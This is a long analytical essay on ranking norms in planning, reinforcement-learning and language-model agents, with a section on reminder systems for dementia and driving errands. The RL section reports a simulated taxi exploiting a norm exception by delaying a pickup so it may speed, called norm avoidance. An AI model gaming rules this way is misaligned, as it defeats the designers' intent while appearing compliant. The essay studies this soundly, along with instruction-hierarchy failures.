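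Suppose the cleaning robot ranks "no injury" strictly first, and moving around the home has a one-in-a-billion chance of tripping somebody. Staying in its dock has no such risk, so the robot never leaves. Lower norms matter only when the risks are exactly equal, which hardly ever happens. With the weights of Kasenberg and Scheutz, a one-in-a-billion risk of injury carries a penalty of only 0.00004, so the robot goes out to clean.

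Weights that reproduce a strict order when outcomes are certain stop doing so once an agent multiplies them by probabilities. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, a 5% chance of violating the top norm has an expected penalty of 5, while a certain violation of the middle norm has a penalty of 10, so the agent risks violating the top norm. It would accept any risk below 10%, a threshold that comes from the assumption that nobody violates a norm more than nine times, not from a judgement about risk. The problem would be worse with the rewards of Veer and colleagues, whose weights roughly double from one rule to the next. A planner that maximised the expected reward would accept nearly a 50% chance of a collision to avoid crossing a solid line. Anyone who adds probabilities to such a system needs to choose the weights again.

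The usual remedy for a strict order is slack, which means treating small differences in the top norm as ties. Suppose the robot ignores differences in the risk of injury of up to one in a million:

| Plan | Risk of injury | Dirty rooms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0.8 in a million | 2 |
| C | 1.6 in a million | 1 |

If the robot compares the plans in pairs, it prefers B to A and C to B, because in each case the risks are close and the preferred plan leaves the rooms cleaner. But it prefers A to C, because the difference in risk is too large to ignore, so its preferences form a cycle. Measuring the slack from the safest available plan removes the cycle and selects B. But if A then becomes impossible, B is the safest plan and C falls within the slack, so the robot switches from B to C although neither plan has changed.

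A fixed threshold is more stable. The robot can treat every plan with a risk below one in a million as satisfying the norm, and use the lower-ranked norms to choose among those plans. It would then choose B whether or not A was available. If no plan meets the threshold, it should take the safest one. Hajieghrary and colleagues use thresholds of this kind for the size of violations, with 0.0001 for safety, 0.04 for the law and 0.5 for comfort.

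Risks below the threshold can still add up. If 10,000 robots each make 100 trips a day, and every trip has a 0.9-in-a-million risk of injury, each trip passes the test but there are an average of 0.9 injuries a day. A limit on the total risk per year would be better than a limit per trip, although the agents would then have to track how much of it they have used.

### Finding numbers that people can defend

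The main difficulty with weights is that somebody has to justify the numbers, and adding thresholds to a strict order introduces the same difficulty. Kasenberg and Scheutz don't explain why an injury should have a weight of 40,000. They also assume that damage to a machine and injury to a person can be measured on the same scale, and they treat a cut finger and a death as the same violation.

People can judge weights more easily when they are stated as exchange rates. Before discounting, the robot's weights make one injury as bad as 200 steps of damage, 8,000 steps of interrupted conversation or 40,000 steps in a dirty home. They also imply that the robot should accept one step of damage to prevent a one-off injury only if the risk of injury is above 0.5%. An owner who has no opinion about the number 40,000 may well object to that threshold.

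The same questions can show where a strict order belongs. For each pair of neighbouring norms, the designer can ask people how many violations of the lower norm would be worse than one violation of the higher. If they give a number, the two norms need weights, and the number roughly estimates the ratio between them. If they insist that no number would be enough, the designer should ask again about a one-in-a-billion risk of violating the higher norm. Many people who would never accept an injury for the sake of clean floors still let a robot move around the house, so they probably want a strict order with a threshold.

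In their introduction, Kasenberg and Scheutz sketch a mixture of the two approaches that ranks classes of norms in order and weights the norms within each class, but their robot uses only weights. A mixed version could put injury in a class of its own, with a limit on the total risk per year, and keep the weights of 200, 5 and 1 for damage, interruptions and dirt. The owner could then adjust the weight on damage without changing the limit on injury risk.

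Planning time would remain a problem, because the time and memory needed by Kasenberg and Scheutz's method grow exponentially with the number of norms. With four norms, the robot has 16 combinations of keeping and suspending norms to consider for every ordinary action. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that the robot could first work out which norms are likely to be relevant and plan with only those.

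## Building the ranking into trained and language-model agents

The cleaning robot and the self-driving cars in the last section consult their norms whenever they plan, so if the owner changes a weight, the next plan reflects it. An agent that has learned its behaviour by trial and error has no list of norms to consult. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers fixed during training, and editing the ranking afterwards doesn't change them.

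Language models have a similar problem. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare them with the expert systems of the 1980s. A developer could give an expert system a rule, which it would store and apply to later questions, and the developer could trace its reasoning. A language model has no such store, so a developer can either write the rule into the prompt, where it affects only the current session, or retrain the model, which is expensive and changes much more than one rule.

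A designer can therefore put the ranking into the training, into separate software that checks the agent's decisions, or into the prompt.

### Subtracting penalties from the reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring in the long run. The obvious way to teach it norms is to subtract a penalty for every violation. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes a self-driving taxi with a customer waiting nearby. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and the taxi may not stop on the road because there is a parking spot close by. After training, it has these estimates:

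| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

With a penalty of 30 per violation, stopping on the road would score 70, more than the 60 for driving at 50 km/h. Any penalty above 40 would prevent this, but a more profitable customer could make the violation worthwhile again. Alcaraz notes that if rewards have no upper limit, no penalty is certain to be large enough. Setting the reward to zero after a violation is no better, because a taxi that expected a reward of −10 would gain by breaking a norm, and a second violation would not reduce its reward further.

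### Learning violations separately

Neufeld's norm-guided agent, which Alcaraz builds on, avoids the problem by learning separate estimates of future reward and future violations. In the strict version, the agent picks the most rewarding action among those with the fewest expected violations. The taxi therefore drives at 50 km/h whatever the fare. Another version accepts any action whose expected violations stay below a threshold. In 2022 Skalse and colleagues published general algorithms for learning several objectives in strict order of priority.

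Discounting makes violations far in the future count for less, as it did for the cleaning robot. Alcaraz therefore recommends not discounting violations in tasks that have an end, although the reported experimental settings include a discount factor of 0.99.

Strict orders also work badly with learned estimates, which are rarely exact. Two equally lawful actions may have estimated violations of 0.001 and 0.002, and the agent will choose the first even if the second is far more rewarding. Alcaraz addresses this with a tolerance, a form of the slack described in the last section. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. A strict agent takes the first. With a tolerance of 0.3, the second also passes the test for violations, and the agent takes it for its higher reward.

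This tolerance applies separately to each decision, so violations can add up, as small risks did in the last section. A taxi with a tolerance of one violation per decision could take ten illegal shortcuts in a row.

### Filtering the actions first

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld et al., 2021) adds a separate reasoner, the supervisor, to a learning agent. The supervisor checks the available actions against the norms and passes only the legal ones to the agent, which chooses the most rewarding. If every action breaks a norm, the system has to choose the least bad one.

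A supervisor can use a new ranking immediately, without retraining. But Alcaraz objects that the supervisor judges actions before their consequences are known. Suppose a taxi can legally turn into a narrow street that it can leave only by driving over the pavement. The supervisor allows the turn, and then every remaining action is illegal. The agent also hasn't learned which illegal action will lead to the fewest violations later. An agent that had learned to predict violations would have avoided the street.

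### What the Pinocchio pipeline adds

Alcaraz calls the pipeline π-NoCCHIO, after the puppet whose companion Jiminy Cricket advises him on right and wrong. It keeps Neufeld's two estimates but adds a judge that decides, after each action, whether the agent has violated a norm. The judge combines models of several stakeholders, called avatars, which supply reasons for and against applying the norm. Suppose the taxi has stopped on a city road:

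- The norm forbids stopping on the road.
- The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis may stop briefly to pick up customers.
- The police avatar answers that there is a car park with free spaces within 40 metres.

Nothing counters the last argument, so it defeats the taxi company's exception and the norm applies. The judge reports a violation, and the taxi learns to expect one when it stops in such places. If two arguments attack each other, the judge can use a priority order among the stakeholders to decide between them.

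After training, the taxi no longer needs the avatars. Removing them keeps the stakeholders' reasoning private, and investigators can reconnect them if there is an accident. But nobody can add a norm without retraining the agent. An operator can still switch existing norms on or off if the agent's training included such changes.

Alcaraz tested the pipeline on a simulated grid of 10 by 10 squares, where a taxi has to pick up a passenger and drive to a building. The norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road, and the last two have exceptions. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes on an ordinary computer. There were four versions of the task:

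- In the basic version, the taxi earned 77 points. The most it could have earned without a violation was 79.
- When time before the pickup cost nothing, it earned the maximum of 140.5 without a violation.
- When an operator sometimes enforced the speed limit despite an exception, it complied.
- When a piece of pavement offered a shortcut, a taxi with a tolerance of one violation took it and a strict taxi didn't. (Alcaraz writes that the strict taxi stayed on the pavement, which must be a slip for the road.)

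In the second version, the taxi earned its perfect score by using an exception to the speed limit. The exception allowed it to speed in the evening with a passenger on board, on the grounds that the passenger was late. Waiting wasn't penalized, so the taxi put off the pickup until evening in order to drive fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Moving the speed limit to the top of the ranking wouldn't have prevented it, because the taxi didn't violate any norm. The designer would have to rewrite the exception to exclude delays the taxi had caused.

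In these experiments, the norms as a group rank above the fare, but no norm ranks above another. The taxi minimises its total number of violations, so speeding once is as bad as driving over one square of pavement. Alcaraz describes two ways to change this. The agent could learn a separate estimate for each norm and compare the estimates in order of priority, or the judge could report a weight for each violation instead of counting it as one. The four tests use neither, so they don't show how well a trained agent would learn a ranking.

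The taxi also learns by breaking norms. During training it chose its actions at random at least a tenth of the time, which is harmless on a grid but could cause harm on a street. A designer would have to do this part of the training in simulation, without being sure that the simulated streets resembled the real ones.

### A priority calculus outside the model

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that keeps a language-model agent running for weeks and checks its actions against ranked norms. A language model first rates how far a proposed output departs from requirements such as "no internal links", and the system combines these ratings into a score between 0 and 1. By default, scores below 0.35 pass. For higher scores, a second stage compares the demands behind the action with the agent's own norms, using fixed rules and no language model.

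Every demand and norm has a level, a grade and a label that marks it as possible or impossible. The grades are "required", "ought" and "indifferent". Brady refers to 14 levels but names only 12. From highest to lowest, these are ethical, legal, prudential, social-political, physical safety, environmental, community, professional, economic, etiquette, aesthetic and operational. The system compares each demand with each norm by applying six rules in order:

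1. Ignore anything impossible.
2. Ignore anything graded "indifferent".
3. A required ethical norm of the agent's beats any demand.
4. Otherwise, the higher level wins.
5. At the same level, "required" beats "ought".
6. If none of these rules applies, the two are compatible.

Because the system compares levels before grades, a legal norm graded "ought" beats a safety norm graded "required". An agent would follow a mild legal recommendation over a strict rule against injuring somebody, unless the operator had listed injury under ethics.

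In Brady's main example, somebody asks the agent to send a client a report that the operator hasn't reviewed. The request contains a required professional demand and an operational "ought". The agent has three relevant norms, and the six comparisons come out like this:

| Demand | Professional norm (required) | Legal norm (required) | Ethical norm (ought) |
|---|---|---|---|
| professional, required | compatible | legal norm wins | ethical norm wins |
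| operational, ought | professional norm wins | legal norm wins | ethical norm wins |

The agent then applies eight more rules to these results to reach a verdict. The second rule prohibits an action if a norm at the legal level or above has won a comparison, so the agent refuses to send the report and cites the operator's authority over it.

Brady's other example shows a flaw in this rule. Somebody asks the agent to research AI regulation for an internal briefing, which is an operational "ought". The legal and ethical norms again win their comparisons, so the rule should prohibit the research. Brady says it doesn't, because the rule applies only when a demand overrides one of the agent's norms. But no demand overrode a legal or ethical norm in the first example either, so on this reading the rule wouldn't block the unreviewed report.

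This happens because rule 4 compares levels without checking whether the demand and the norm conflict. Researching a law doesn't break it, and the first stage would normally let such a harmless request through, but a designer who reuses the calculus should add a test for conflict before rule 4.

Brady checked the six rules on every possible pair of norms. With 14 levels, three grades and two labels, there are 84 kinds of norm, which make 7,056 pairs. Every pair had an outcome, each pair always gave the same outcome, and making a norm stronger never weakened its position.

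The published counts suggest another error, however. Half of the 84 kinds are impossible, so three quarters of the pairs contain at least one impossible member, yet the first rule applied to only half of the pairs. All the reported counts match those of a program that applies the first two rules only to demands. An agent with this error could refuse a request because of a duty it cannot fulfill.

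There is little evidence of how the calculus performs in use. Brady ran the system for 23 days with a single operator, and its safety checks rejected or called for changes to 37% of the 4,835 items they evaluated. Brady attributes this high rate to ongoing development and says the formal tests don't show whether the system makes an agent safer.

### Rankings stated in the prompt

Developers already train language models to rank instructions by their source, usually with the system's instructions above the user's and the user's above text from tools. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can also follow a longer ranking that appears only in the prompt. In half of their 853 tasks, the model writes a short program while following 12 style rules, such as indenting with tabs or with two spaces. Each rule has a number, and the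 prompt states that the lower number wins when two rules conflict. These tasks have an average of about ten conflicts and six winning rules each.

In April 2026 the best models passed fewer than half of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed about 40%. These scores may understate how well the models rank rules, because a program passes only if it works and follows every winning rule. A model that followed each of six rules 86% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all six about 40% of the time (0.86⁶). The score also doesn't show whether a model misread the ranking or simply failed to follow a rule, such as one requiring tabs.

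A separate comparison shows that ranking itself causes some of the errors. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of levels but kept the number of winning rules the same, the models' scores fell. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also lost more than 8% when only the format of the ranking changed. Some models gave different results when the numbers changed but their order didn't. A program that compares priorities treats 82 against 61 the same as 2 against 1, but a designer can't assume that a language model will.

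*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) controls for ordinary mistakes by including each task in its benchmark with and without a conflicting lower-priority instruction. The drop in performance between the two versions measures the effect of the conflict.

### Where the ranking gets lost

When two instructions conflict, a model that breaks the higher-ranked one may have overlooked it, ranked the two wrongly, or ranked them correctly but not followed the ranking. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, tried to tell these failures apart by examining the reasoning that some models write out before answering. They used 541 tasks in which the system and user instructions conflict on matters such as capital letters or word counts, and inserted zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between the two instructions.

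When nothing separated the instructions, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed mostly by ranking them wrongly. As the gap between them grew, it more often overlooked the higher-ranked one. Gemma-4-31B-IT showed a similar shift but failed less often overall. These diagnoses depend on the models' written reasoning, which Kariyappa and Suh treat as evidence rather than a perfect record of how a model reached its answer.

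In another test, the system told Gemma to answer only in English and a later message asked for French. Gemma obeyed the system 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. It was almost always right when asked directly whether the instructions conflicted, so it could recognise the conflict but didn't use this ability when it answered.

Kariyappa and Suh therefore gave the model a separate checking step. One version looks for conflicts in the input while the model works on its answer. The other reviews the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if needed, which takes longer but can catch all three kinds of failure. For Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, the better version reduced violations in the rule-following tasks by 81% to 99%. Springdrift also separates the check from the action, but in Kariyappa and Suh's method the checker is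 itself a language model, so it can make mistakes too.

### Knowing a norm and ranking it

The tests described so far supply the ranking, but several others measure whether a model understands norms at all. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) gave five models 30 short stories about norms such as queuing and not littering, and asked what the norm was and whether anybody had broken it. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL got more than 96% right, but all five models did worse when the stories were comic strips.

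Formal rules are harder for language models. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a classic puzzle about which facts to check to find a violation. If a guard must unlock the door when it is sunny, the correct answer is to check what the guard did on a sunny day and what the weather was when the guard left without unlocking it. Three of nine models solved this example and five solved a similar one about a lawyer, but both examples were included to illustrate errors, and the counts are not overall scores. In *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), which covers legal and policy rules, the best result on the hard tax calculations was 44.4% in April 2026. None of these three tests requires a model to judge which of two norms matters more.

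Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, come closer. Their models read about a scene with several objects and an ambiguous request, such as "hand me the mug" when one mug is clean and two are dirty. The right answer depends on a norm, in this case that people should drink from clean mugs. Two of the nine categories contain conflicts, such as whether to clear up a hazard or a dirty object first. The table gives the scores for four of the 12 models, which date from 2024 and 2025:

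| Model | Norms not listed | Norms listed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 99.6% |

The average over all 12 models rose from 44% to 71%. GPT-4.1 would have got 98% of the scenes in the two conflict categories right even if all its remaining errors were there. But the norms in these categories are themselves priorities, such as putting hazards before dirty items, so if the list included them, the model didn't have to work out the ranking.

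The answer key is also weakest on ranking. The 2,000 conflict scenes are variations on only eight originals. When people judged these originals, 37% of answers in one conflict category and 31% in the other named only the object that Abrams and colleagues considered correct, compared with 59% for serving with clean items. A model that chose a different object in a conflict scene may have ranked the norms as many people would.

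A test could separate knowing norms from ranking them by using three versions of each scene. The first would list the norms without a ranking, the second would add the ranking most people endorse, and the third would reverse that ranking. A model that knows the norms but can't rank them would fail only the first version, while one that always follows its own ranking could pass the first two and fail the third. Zhang and colleagues already do something like the third version by assigning priorities at random, but they use tabs and spaces, where few people would mind if the model got the order wrong.

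## Comparing the methods on one example: two forgotten items before a drive

A driver is about to leave for an appointment in bright sun and has forgotten both the car keys and the sunglasses. There is time to go back for only one of them. Arriving is worth *V* more than staying at home, and driving dazzled costs 2, mostly because it makes a crash more likely. These numbers are illustrative, and they give the following values:

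| | Without sunglasses | With sunglasses |
|---|---|---|
| Without keys | 0 | 0 |
| With keys | *V* − 2 | *V* |

If *V* is 10, going back for the keys gives 8 and going back for the sunglasses gives 0, so the driver should fetch the keys and put up with the glare. If *V* is 1, driving with the keys alone gives −1, so the driver should stay at home. The decision changes at *V* = 2, so an agent advising the driver only needs to know whether the trip is worth more than the danger.

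### The same drive under each method

An app that used the norms of Tielman and colleagues would tell the driver to fetch both items and couldn't help with the choice.

A fixed order that puts necessary steps first gives the keys priority, which is correct when *V* is 10. When *V* is 1, the driver fetches the keys, sets off dazzled and ends up with −1, because the order ranks the parts of a drive without comparing driving with staying at home. Putting the sunglasses first leaves the driver beside a locked car. The driver loses nothing by this when *V* is 1, but only by luck, and misses out on a gain of 8 when *V* is 10. A designer could rank "don't drive dazzled" strictly above "arrive", but the driver would then stay at home even if the appointment was at a hospital and *V* was 1,000.

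With separate value scores, the result depends on how the keys are scored. Finding them promotes no value in itself, so they may score 0, while the sunglasses score 2 in bright sun. An app that chose the higher score would send the driver back for the sunglasses and lose 8 when *V* is 10. Scoring the keys at the whole value of the trip corrects this case, since 10 is more than 2. But when *V* is 1, the sunglasses again score higher, 2 to 1, because their score includes protecting the driver's eyes on a drive that can't take place.

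Fines work differently because they change the driver's own calculation. Suppose a driver ignores the danger, and the police fine every dazzled driver. When *V* is 1, a fine of 0.5 still leaves a gain of 0.5, so the driver sets off. A fine of 3 turns the gain into a loss of 2, so the driver stays at home. When *V* is 10, neither fine stops the drive, which is the right result.

A fine of 3 is slightly too high, though. When *V* is 2.5, it prevents a drive that would have been worth 0.5. A fine of 2, equal to the harm, would stop only the drives that aren't worth making. A careful driver who already counts the danger needs no fine at all. With a fine of 3, this driver would count 5 against driving dazzled and give up a trip with a *V* of 4 that was worth making. Fines are also a poor guide to which item to fetch. Nobody fines people for leaving their keys behind, so an agent that ranked the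 two errands by their fines would fetch the sunglasses.

Numerical weights give the right answer if they apply to outcomes. Suppose the penalty is *V* for not arriving and 2 for driving dazzled. When *V* is 10, the driver should go, because driving dazzled has the smaller penalty. When *V* is 1, the driver should stay at home. But if the designer attaches the same penalties to leaving the keys and the sunglasses behind, the agent makes the same mistake as with separate value scores. When *V* is 1, it fetches the sunglasses and leaves the keys, because the penalty is 2 for leaving the sunglasses and only 1 for leaving the keys.

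The table leaves out the fines themselves, which are a loss to the driver but a gain to somebody else:

| Method | *V* = 10 | *V* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| keys first | drives dazzled: 8 | drives dazzled: −1 |
| never drive dazzled | stays at home: 0 | stays at home: 0 |
| separate scores (keys 0, sunglasses 2) | fetches sunglasses: 0 | fetches sunglasses: 0 |
| fine of 0.5, driver ignores danger | drives dazzled: 8 | drives dazzled: −1 |
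| fine of 3, driver ignores danger | drives dazzled: 8 | stays at home: 0 |
| penalties for outcomes | drives dazzled: 8 | stays at home: 0 |

A trained agent could fail in the same way as the fixed order. If all its practice trips were worth 10, it would have learned to fetch the keys but would have had no reason to learn when to stay at home.

### Why the agent should compare outcomes

The sunglasses are worth 2 on any trip the driver would make anyway, but they are worth nothing without the keys, because the driver needs the keys to drive. Adding separate scores of 10 for the keys and 2 for the sunglasses would value the two items together at 12, although the complete drive is worth only 10.

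On a minor trip, when *V* is 1, a driver with only the keys should stay at home, and a driver with only the sunglasses has to. With both, the drive is worth 1. The sunglasses are therefore necessary for making this drive worthwhile, though not for driving itself. A designer who permanently labels them "helpful" can't represent this.

An agent can handle both cases by calculating the value of each set of items that the driver could fetch:

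value = max{0, *n* × (*V* − *L*)}

Here *n* is 1 if the driver has done every necessary step and 0 otherwise, and *L* is the total loss from the helpful steps left out. The zero stands for staying at home. The formula assumes that the losses add up, but they don't when items can replace each other, such as sunglasses and a peaked cap.

The cost of 2 could stand for a one-in-10,000 chance of a crash that does 20,000 units of harm. If the driver has set a limit of one in 100,000 on the chance of a crash per trip, the agent should advise staying at home even when *V* is 10.

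In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*, Boger, Poupart and colleagues also put most of the value on the outcome. They designed a decision model for COACH, a system that monitors a person with dementia washing their hands and gives spoken prompts when the person needs help. Finishing the task earns 300 points, while each step earns only 3. Each prompt deducts 4, 5 or 7 points, with larger deductions for more detailed prompts.

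The points earned for a step are therefore never enough to justify a prompt. Even if the prompt with the smallest deduction were certain to get the step done, it would lose 1 point more than the step earned. It is worth giving only if it also raises the chance of finishing by at least 1/300, or a third of a percentage point. Boger and colleagues based the numbers on brief contact with caregivers, earlier trials and many test versions of the model, and they were still adjusting the numbers. When they computed the system's plans, they also set the deduction for calling a caregiver at 1,000 points so that the system would never call one, which in effect banned the action.

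### When a reminder is worth the interruption

So far the driver has certainly forgotten both items. A support agent usually has to decide whether to speak up before it knows. Kamar and Horvitz (2011), in *Jogger*, describe a program that makes this decision for meetings. Slightly simplified, it gives a reminder if

*a* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *a* is the chance that the person would attend the meeting if they remembered it, *q* is the chance that they have forgotten it, *L* is the loss from missing it, and *c* is the cost of the interruption. The full formula adds a term for people who remember the meeting but forget a detail, such as the room, and arrive late. The program learns the probabilities from calendar entries that users have labelled. It also asks users to put a price on missing a meeting of high, medium or low priority.

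For the drive, suppose that *V* is 10, the sun is shining and the trip is certain, so *a* is 1. The driver forgets the keys on 2% of days and the sunglasses on 30%, and a reminder costs 0.1:

| Item | Chance of forgetting | Loss | Expected loss | Expected loss minus cost of reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| sunglasses | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Both reminders are worthwhile. If the agent can give only one, it should mention the sunglasses, even though forgetting the keys would cause five times the loss. Choosing by the size of the loss alone would favour the keys. That choice would be right if the agent knew that the driver had forgotten both items, or thought the driver equally likely to have forgotten either, but neither is true here.

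The decision also depends on the other numbers. If there is only a 10% chance of sun, the expected loss from forgetting the sunglasses falls to 0.06, and the agent should not mention them. The rule also assumes that people act on reminders. If the driver acts on only one in five, the benefits fall to 0.04 for the keys and 0.12 for the sunglasses, and the agent should no longer mention the keys.

An agent can use the same comparison to decide when to do more than remind. Suppose a patient's pillbox is still closed in the afternoon, so there is a 90% chance that the patient has forgotten the pills. Missing the heart medicine counts as a loss of 100, missing the vitamin tablet as 0.1, calling the doctor as 5 and giving a reminder as 0.1. The expected loss for the vitamin is 0.09, which is too small to justify even a reminder. For the heart medicine it is 90, so the agent should remind the patient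 at once, because a reminder is such a small loss, and call the doctor if the patient doesn't respond. If missing a pill counted as a loss of 2, the expected loss would be 1.8, which would justify a reminder but not a call.

Someone has to estimate both how often people forget a step and how much it matters, since neither can be inferred from the other. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, points out that the consequences of a slip depend mostly on the circumstances. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but a similar slip in a nuclear power plant can contribute to a disaster. *Memory Problems at Work* (2016) reports two ways of collecting such data. In one study, people wrote down their memory problems as they occurred, and in another, people rated the frequency and severity of different types on a questionnaire.

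### Omissions that reveal themselves

A diary can't record omissions that its writer never notices. The two items in the example differ in how easily a driver notices they are missing. A driver who forgets the keys finds out on reaching the car and can usually walk back for them, but one who forgets sunglasses may not notice until driving into the sun with nowhere to turn round.

The loss of 10 for the keys is therefore too high on most days. Let *d* be the chance that the driver discovers the omission in time to correct it, and *r* the cost of doing so. The average loss from forgetting is then

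*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *L*

Suppose walking back counts as a loss of 0.5. The driver discovers missing keys in time in 95% of cases and missing sunglasses in 20%. The average loss is 0.975 for the keys and 1.7 for the sunglasses. Multiplying these losses by the chances of forgetting each item gives about 0.02 and 0.51. If a reminder counts as a loss of 0.1, the agent should mention the sunglasses but not the keys.

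This reverses if the front door locks itself and the house key is on the same ring, because the driver discovers the missing keys at the car but can't go back in for them. The average loss is then close to 10 again, and the reminder has to come before the door closes.

The omission of a necessary step can go unnoticed. Dismukes (2007) describes five airline accidents in the United States in which pilots inadvertently left out a routine step. In two of them, the crew hadn't set the flaps and slats for take-off. A third crew didn't set the hydraulic pumps to high before landing, so the landing gear didn't extend. A fourth didn't switch on the heating for an airspeed sensor, and a fifth didn't arm the spoilers that help the aircraft stop. An aircraft can taxi to the runway with its flaps in the wrong position, so the crew may not discover the error until it is too late to correct.

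Reason argues that omissions are probably the most common type of human error because people can lose a step at several stages. They can leave it out of the plan, forget the intention, skip the action, or fail to notice the gap when they check their progress. In one of his examples, someone comes home to find a letter they had meant to post still on the hall table. They had noticed nothing missing during the walk. An agent should use most of its reminders for steps like this, where the rest of the activity goes smoothly without the step and the loss is large enough to matter.

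### COACH and the steps people skip

In *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008) tested COACH, a system that prompts people who often leave out steps. The trial involved six people in a care home in Toronto, five with moderate dementia and one with severe dementia. Each washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks. A caregiver helped in the first and third phases. In the second and fourth, she waited in the hallway while COACH tracked the person's hands with a camera and gave prompts over a loudspeaker, with a video for the most detailed ones.

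The participants with moderate dementia completed an average of 4.4 of the five steps without human help when COACH was off, and 4.9 when it was on. The caregiver had to step in an average of 0.6 times per wash with COACH on, down from 1.7, a drop of about two thirds, though the abstract gives 60%. Performance fell when the researchers removed COACH and recovered when they brought it back, so the participants hadn't simply learned the routine.

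The prompts can't easily explain the whole improvement. Participants ignored 253 of COACH's 299 prompts and completed only 30 steps correctly in response to a prompt. Some of the gain may have come from the caregiver's absence. When she was in the room, she prompted whenever she thought it necessary, perhaps sometimes before a participant had a chance to manage alone. A phase with neither COACH nor the caregiver would have tested this, but it would have left people with dementia without help.

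One participant washed her hands almost independently but consistently left out the soap. COACH reminded her nearly every time and she ignored it, but she responded when the caregiver asked. Her published score of five independent steps out of five is hard to reconcile with this description, so the group's improvement may be slightly overstated. For a user like her, the agent should call a person instead of repeating a reminder that doesn't work.

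The data for each step show where COACH met errors and where it raised false alarms:

| Step | Errors by participants | Correct prompts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn on the water | 17 | 16 | 7 |
| use the soap | 73 | 62 | 107 |
| rinse | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| turn off the water | 51 | 48 | 18 |
| use the towel | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Using soap and turning off the water account for 124 of the 165 errors. Both steps are easy to skip without noticing, since people can rinse their hands without soap and dry them while the tap is running. People notice at once if they forget to turn on the water. The pattern fits the idea of self-revealing omissions but is weak evidence for it, because the counts can include several prompts for one omission and one participant probably made many of the soap errors.

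Slightly more than half of COACH's prompts were false alarms. These irritated and confused participants, who were then less likely to finish the task even if later prompts were correct. One participant told the machine to shut up. When COACH missed an error, participants were usually unable to finish alone, but they seemed less frustrated. A fixed cost of 0.1 per reminder leaves out the way a false alarm can make later reminders less effective. The cost should be higher for a reminder that is likely to be wrong, especially if the user has already heard several of those.

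### Newer prompting systems

Later studies have mostly tested other devices and kinds of prompt. *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia* (Cannings, Brookman and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of home experiments with a tablet. Spoken instructions worked better than symbolic sounds or silence, while the type of picture made no significant difference. Care partners rated 74% to 81% of the prompts as useful for people with mild or moderate dementia, but only 37% for people with severe dementia. COACH had a similar limit. Its participant with severe dementia completed more steps alone but needed the caregiver as often as before.

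Cannings and colleagues also divided handwashing into one, three or seven prompts. Care partners rated 82%, 88% and 92% of the prompts as useful, respectively. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the figure for a single prompt comes from only 11 trials. A single prompt to "wash and dry your hands" can seem useful even when the person has left out the soap. The researchers therefore asked care partners to tick off each step as well, and one noted a tap that was still dripping.

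Siow, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision AI-Based Gamified Cognitive Prosthesis for Executive Function*, used a camera to guide 12 people with mild dementia through boiling a plastic egg in a model cooker. The median time fell from about 135 seconds without guidance to 92 with it, and a score for how much help people needed fell from 4.25 to 1. Everyone did the task without guidance first, so practice may explain part of the gain. The number of steps done correctly didn't change significantly, because most people already scored close to the maximum.

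That system makes the user correct each mistake before it moves on, so it treats all six steps as necessary. This is reasonable for boiling an egg but would be frustrating in an app for drivers. If a driver couldn't find the sunglasses, the app would never move on to the keys.

Voice assistants can give reminders throughout the day. Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program*, randomly assigned 30 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment to 12 weeks of personalised prompts from an Amazon Alexa device or to usual care with weekly information emails. Of the 15 people with the device, nine met or exceeded their goals, which included taking medication and getting to appointments. The usual-care group set no goals, so we can't tell from this trial how many people would have met their goals without the device. Only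 one questionnaire measure, the use of memory strategies, differed significantly between the groups.

Average adherence was 70%, but this only means that people responded to at least one prompt for a goal in 70% of the weeks. Someone who answered once a week and missed all their other pills could score 100%. Usability was mediocre, at 56 out of 100.

The wider evidence is mixed too. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness*, a scoping review, covers 13 studies of digital prompts. In five of them, spoken or recorded prompts significantly improved how well people with dementia completed daily activities. Language models may make prompts more flexible. *Co‐creating CUE‐D* (Dove, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice assistant that uses them to tailor cues to each person, but the team was still recruiting 20 people with dementia to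 help design it.

### Four tests for a ranking

A designer can try out a ranking before giving it to an agent. The drive provides one case for each test, with a known answer to compare with the agent's choice:

| Test | Case | Correct result | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
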